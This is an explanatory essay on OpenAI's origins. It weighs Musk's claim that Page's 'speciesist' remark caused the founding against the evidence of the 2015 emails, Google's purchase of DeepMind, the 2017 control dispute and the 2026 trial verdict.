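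*A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who complains that Williams underestimates how much preferring humans resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. The complaint about racism has some force. A racist who dropped the false claims and just said "they're my people" would be appealing to loyalty in much the same way, and would still be wrong. *Why I am not a successionist* admits that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, and bases its opposition to replacing humans on a biologically hardwired preference for one's own kind. But calling the preference natural doesn't help much, since hostility to strangers may be partly hardwired too.

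Loyalty can justify some actions but not others. A mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but she may not kill the stranger's child to give her own a better life. Musk's request for safeguards is much closer to the rescue. Loyalty would not entitle people to use conscious machines however they liked. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argues that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Shulman and Bostrom (2021) warn in *Sharing the world with digital minds* that ignoring such minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. For example, if every copy of a program had a vote, whoever could make copies fastest would win elections.

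Williams knew that his case would be harder to make if humans ever met beings who could argue back. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens concluding that things in our part of the universe would never improve until we were gone. People who had given up all partiality to humans might have to agree with them, and he thought the only question left would be, "Which side are you on?" The argument between Musk and Page is close to this, with machines in place of the aliens. Williams's example also suggests that a superintelligence could be as benevolent as Page hoped and still decide to get rid of us.

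However, it may not be obvious who counts as one of us. Sauchelli points out that this depends on what we are. If each of us is a human organism, a digital mind cannot be one of us, but if we are minds, perhaps some digital minds could be. Page reportedly expected humans to merge with machines, and Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

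## Did the argument and the sale lead to OpenAI?

The founders' emails give the most support to Google's ownership of DeepMind as the cause of OpenAI's founding. Musk's older disagreement with Page probably helps explain why Musk agreed to take part. Page's remark at the Napa party on 18 July 2015 cannot have given anyone the idea, because Sam Altman had proposed the laboratory to Musk in May and Musk had agreed to a detailed plan in June.

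### How Musk has told the story

When Musk spoke to Carlson in 2023, he presented the insult as the end of a longer disagreement, and he has called it "the last straw".

Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024. According to the Bloomberg reporters Metz and Ghaffary (2024), he accused the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of straying from a mission to build responsible AI and becoming beholden to Microsoft. By December, OpenAI (2024) was complaining that he had tried four times in less than a year to reframe his claims. The founders' original reasons for starting OpenAI now mattered legally, because Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed those reasons.

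Musk told the simplest version of the story on the witness stand in April 2026: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". Roytburg, paraphrasing the same testimony, wrote that Musk's concerns about AI "crystallized" at a meeting with Page in 2015. That claim is milder and more believable, since Musk must already have had the concerns.

In July 2026, two months after losing the case, Musk told The Economist that OpenAI had sped up the race to build AI. His remark fits poorly with the account that he founded OpenAI to make AI safer, though it concerns OpenAI's effects and is not evidence of what Page said.

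### What the emails of 2015 show

Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. His email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages from the lawsuit and OpenAI's posts. Altman had concluded that almost definitely nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

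On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology. When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all." This exchange took place 24 days before the Napa party, and DeepMind's safety board did not meet until August.

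Musk's claim that the insult was the last straw is hard to defend even if Page used the word before Altman's email, perhaps in one of the private talks, or in 2013, the date Isaacson gives. Musk would then have taken it quietly for months or years and acted only when Altman wrote to him.

A better defence is that agreeing to a plan by email is easy, and Musk's commitment grew a great deal after July. In October, Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Musk wanted to discuss governance first, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. By 22 November, he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. An alarming evening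 with Page could have contributed to this change.

Musk gave no sign in these emails that it did. In November he explained his growing involvement by saying that AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat and that "action should follow belief". He came closest to the subject of the quarrel when discussing the new laboratory's name. He liked the idea of a name related to the computer scientist Alan Turing, but wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because that "sounds too much like we are replacing humans".

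In April 2016 The New York Times asked Musk to respond to Zuckerberg, who had called his fears hysterical. Musk wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", and that "That is why we created OpenAI." He wrote this nine months after the party and ten years before he gave the jury a different reason. The litigants chose many of the published emails to suit their own cases, so conclusions drawn from missing emails need caution. But Musk's lawyers had strong reason to show the jury a 2015 email that mentioned the insult, and none has surfaced. At most, the insult probably made Musk more determined to do something he had already agreed to do.

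### The longer disagreement, and DeepMind

The timing suggests that the disagreement with Page could have contributed to OpenAI's founding. Musk had pleaded with Hassabis in late 2013 not to let Page control the future of AI, and Vance's biography, which describes Musk's worries about Page's robots, came out in the same month as Altman's first email. These worries plausibly made Musk receptive when Altman proposed a rival to Google.

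However, this explains only Musk's part in OpenAI. Altman had the idea, and there is no sign that he got it from Musk's arguments with Page. The importance of the disagreement therefore depends on how much OpenAI needed Musk, and it seems to have needed him badly at first. The Verge describes a funding plan from early 2016 under which Musk would give $20 million a year for three years, Altman $10 million and other donors $5 million, making Musk the source of more than half the money. (He eventually gave about $38 million, far short of a billion.) Altman might have found the money elsewhere, but in October 2015 he was still waiting for Gates to commit and did not expect Zuckerberg to help.

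The emails point much more directly to Google's ownership of DeepMind as a cause of OpenAI's founding. Altman's first message was about getting ahead of Google. In November 2015 Musk proposed calling the laboratory "Freemind", because the name suggested an AI that everyone could use, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The ring, from Tolkien's novels, gives its owner power over everyone else. Musk gave Brockman a further reason in an exchange printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). He also liked "Freeman", the name of the scientist hero of the video game *Half-Life*, and thought it sounded like "maximum freedom of action for humanity".

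Musk still feared DeepMind after OpenAI opened. In February 2016 he thought DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would likely pass 10 per cent within two to three years. Three days later he wrote, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In January 2018 he told OpenAI's leaders that without dramatic action everyone except Google would become irrelevant. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He added that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of Hassabis.

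Hassabis is an odd person to find there, since Musk had once appealed to him for help against Page. By 2018 Musk feared Hassabis himself, so perhaps he would have feared an independent DeepMind too and wanted a rival to it. But an independent DeepMind would have been short of money, and Musk explicitly took account of DeepMind's resources in his February 2016 estimate, when those resources were largely Google's. The sale had also ended his shareholding, which had been his way of keeping an eye on the company.

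Even without DeepMind, Google was strong in AI because it had Hinton's group and Google Brain, so Altman might have wanted a competitor to it even if the sale had never happened. Google had also owned DeepMind for sixteen months before Altman wrote to Musk, so the purchase alone did not produce OpenAI. It still explains OpenAI's founding better than anything Page said, because it put the laboratory Musk feared most inside a company that could pay for whatever the laboratory needed. Without the sale, Musk would probably have had much less reason to back a new laboratory with his money and name in 2015.

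### Whether the nonprofit was Google's opposite

Musk's account of the founding also says that OpenAI was an open nonprofit because that was the opposite of Google. The emails only partly support this. Altman suggested the nonprofit in his first message. On 20 November 2015, he wrote that the laboratory would be a Delaware nonprofit under Y Combinator's name. Musk wanted it to be independent and thought that paying people partly in Y Combinator stock would muddy their incentives. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote. A C corp is an ordinary American company, which can have shareholders and pay them profits.

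OpenAI quotes this email in its 2024 timeline as proof that Musk questioned the nonprofit from the start. The timeline's entry for that month leaves out his "Freemind" email, which proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3" (a tax-exempt charity) whose surplus revenue would go into its own reserves. The Verge dates the Freemind email only to November, but the email mentions a great call with Brockman, and Brockman thanked Musk for a call on the 22nd. So Musk probably wrote it about two days after suggesting a standard company. He seems to have changed his mind quickly and was not insisting on a for-profit. By 8 December he was drafting an announcement of a nonprofit free of any obligation to generate financial returns.

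Musk called his plan the opposite of DeepMind's, contrasting free access with control by a single owner. That contrast does date from 2015, but it fits the word "open" better than "nonprofit", because he could have pursued free access through a company as well as a charity.

Whatever Musk told the public about open source, in private he accepted that OpenAI's openness was temporary and partly a way to hire people. Three weeks after the launch he received an email, which The Verge attributes to Hassabis, warning that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever, whom OpenAI had just recruited from Google, answered that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being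 because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup".

Within a year, DeepMind's progress made him doubt the nonprofit form as well. "Deepmind is moving very fast," he wrote in December 2016 to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company. He said that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", since people there felt less urgency. Brockman wrote in July 2017 that Musk thought the nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might no longer be. Musk may have wanted a nonprofit mainly as an answer to Google, but he gave it up once it seemed to make competing with the company harder.

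### How the friendship with Page ended

Metz and colleagues write that Musk and Page stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk testified that Page cut him off for recruiting Sutskever, which can be dated to 11 December 2015. That morning, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI, and that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering" researchers at a conference. Musk asked whether Sutskever had come back with "a solid yes". At 12:15, with the public announcement due at 1:30, Altman reported that Sutskever had just given his word.

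The two explanations are therefore about five months apart, and the safety board's August meeting, which both men attended, is slight evidence against the earlier one. In Musk's favour, losing a leading researcher to a friend is a good reason to be angry, and the emails confirm that Google tried to keep Sutskever. Brockman wrote two months later of the numbers Google "threw at Ilya". But only Musk has reported that Page felt betrayed, and the emails show Altman getting the final answer from Sutskever, so Musk may be exaggerating his own part in the recruitment. The two men may also have had different reasons, with Musk becoming less friendly after July and Page refusing to speak to him after December.

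If Musk is right about Sutskever, his friendship with Page ended because of OpenAI, not because Page called him a speciesist. His two stories can both be true only if he was offended enough in July to build a competitor but was still willing to stay friends with Page while building it.

### The power struggle at OpenAI

At the trial, OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, gave the jury a different account. He said Musk had lost a power struggle and was suing out of "sour grapes" now that he had his own for-profit AI company, xAI. Roytburg quotes Savitt as saying, "My clients had the nerve to go on and succeed without him."

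The struggle took place in the summer and autumn of 2017. Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had come to think that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for computers, and they were negotiating over who would own and run it. In September, Musk's financial adviser sent him a table of shares, described as Brockman and Sutskever's proposal, that gave Musk 51.2 per cent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 per cent each. Sutskever suggested three board seats for Musk, but Musk wanted the right to appoint four members, against one for each of the others. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to twelve or more.

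On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever backed away from the proposed structure. Their letter, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* prints in full, begins by admitting that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world if OpenAI succeeded. They wrote that the structure would give Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want that, but the negotiation had shown them that control was extremely important to him. For instance, he had said that he hated being a chief executive but had to be one so that everyone would know who was in charge. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

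Musk answered nine minutes later, according to the timestamps: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said they could either leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they had firmly committed to stay. The letter had also criticised Altman because his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

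Brockman and Sutskever had an interest in the outcome, so their view of Musk is not neutral. But they wrote it to Musk himself, six years before he sued, while telling him how much they wanted to work with him. They also assumed that his fear of Hassabis was sincere, which is good evidence that it was, since they were arguing with him.

The episode also helps answer a question the DeepMind sale left open, whether Musk wanted to keep AI out of any one person's hands or to control it himself. In August 2017 his aide Shivon Zilis had reported that Brockman and Sutskever considered one demand non-negotiable, an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI after the first two or three years. Someone whose only concern was a dictatorship should have welcomed this. Musk called it all "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start a company. Her memo also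 covered other disputes, including how much time he would spend at OpenAI, so he may have been annoyed about those. Even so, it is hard to believe from these exchanges that fear of a dictator was his only motive.

Savitt's account explains Musk's departure better than it explains OpenAI's beginning. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018. That November he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a "counterweight to Google/Deepmind" and would attempt the same thing through Tesla. He could have left both because he lost the struggle and because he had given up on OpenAI's chances, but neither reason explains why he had joined.

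### The verdict

Musk lost on 18 May 2026, when the nine jurors found, after deliberating for about two hours, that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims the same day. California allows three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware. Musk testified that he had trusted Altman's reassurances and concluded that the charity had been "stolen" only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had known of the for-profit plan since at least 2017, had pushed for it himself and had even registered a company for it.

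The verdict settles nothing about Page. The Decoder (2026) notes, citing the verdict form, that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits and never reached the allegations. Musk emphasized this afterwards, writing that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. That overstates his position, since the jury did not find that they had stolen anything. OpenAI also cannot claim that the jury accepted its account of 2015.

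Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). As of early December 2026, there is no report that he has filed the appeal or that the court has ruled on one.
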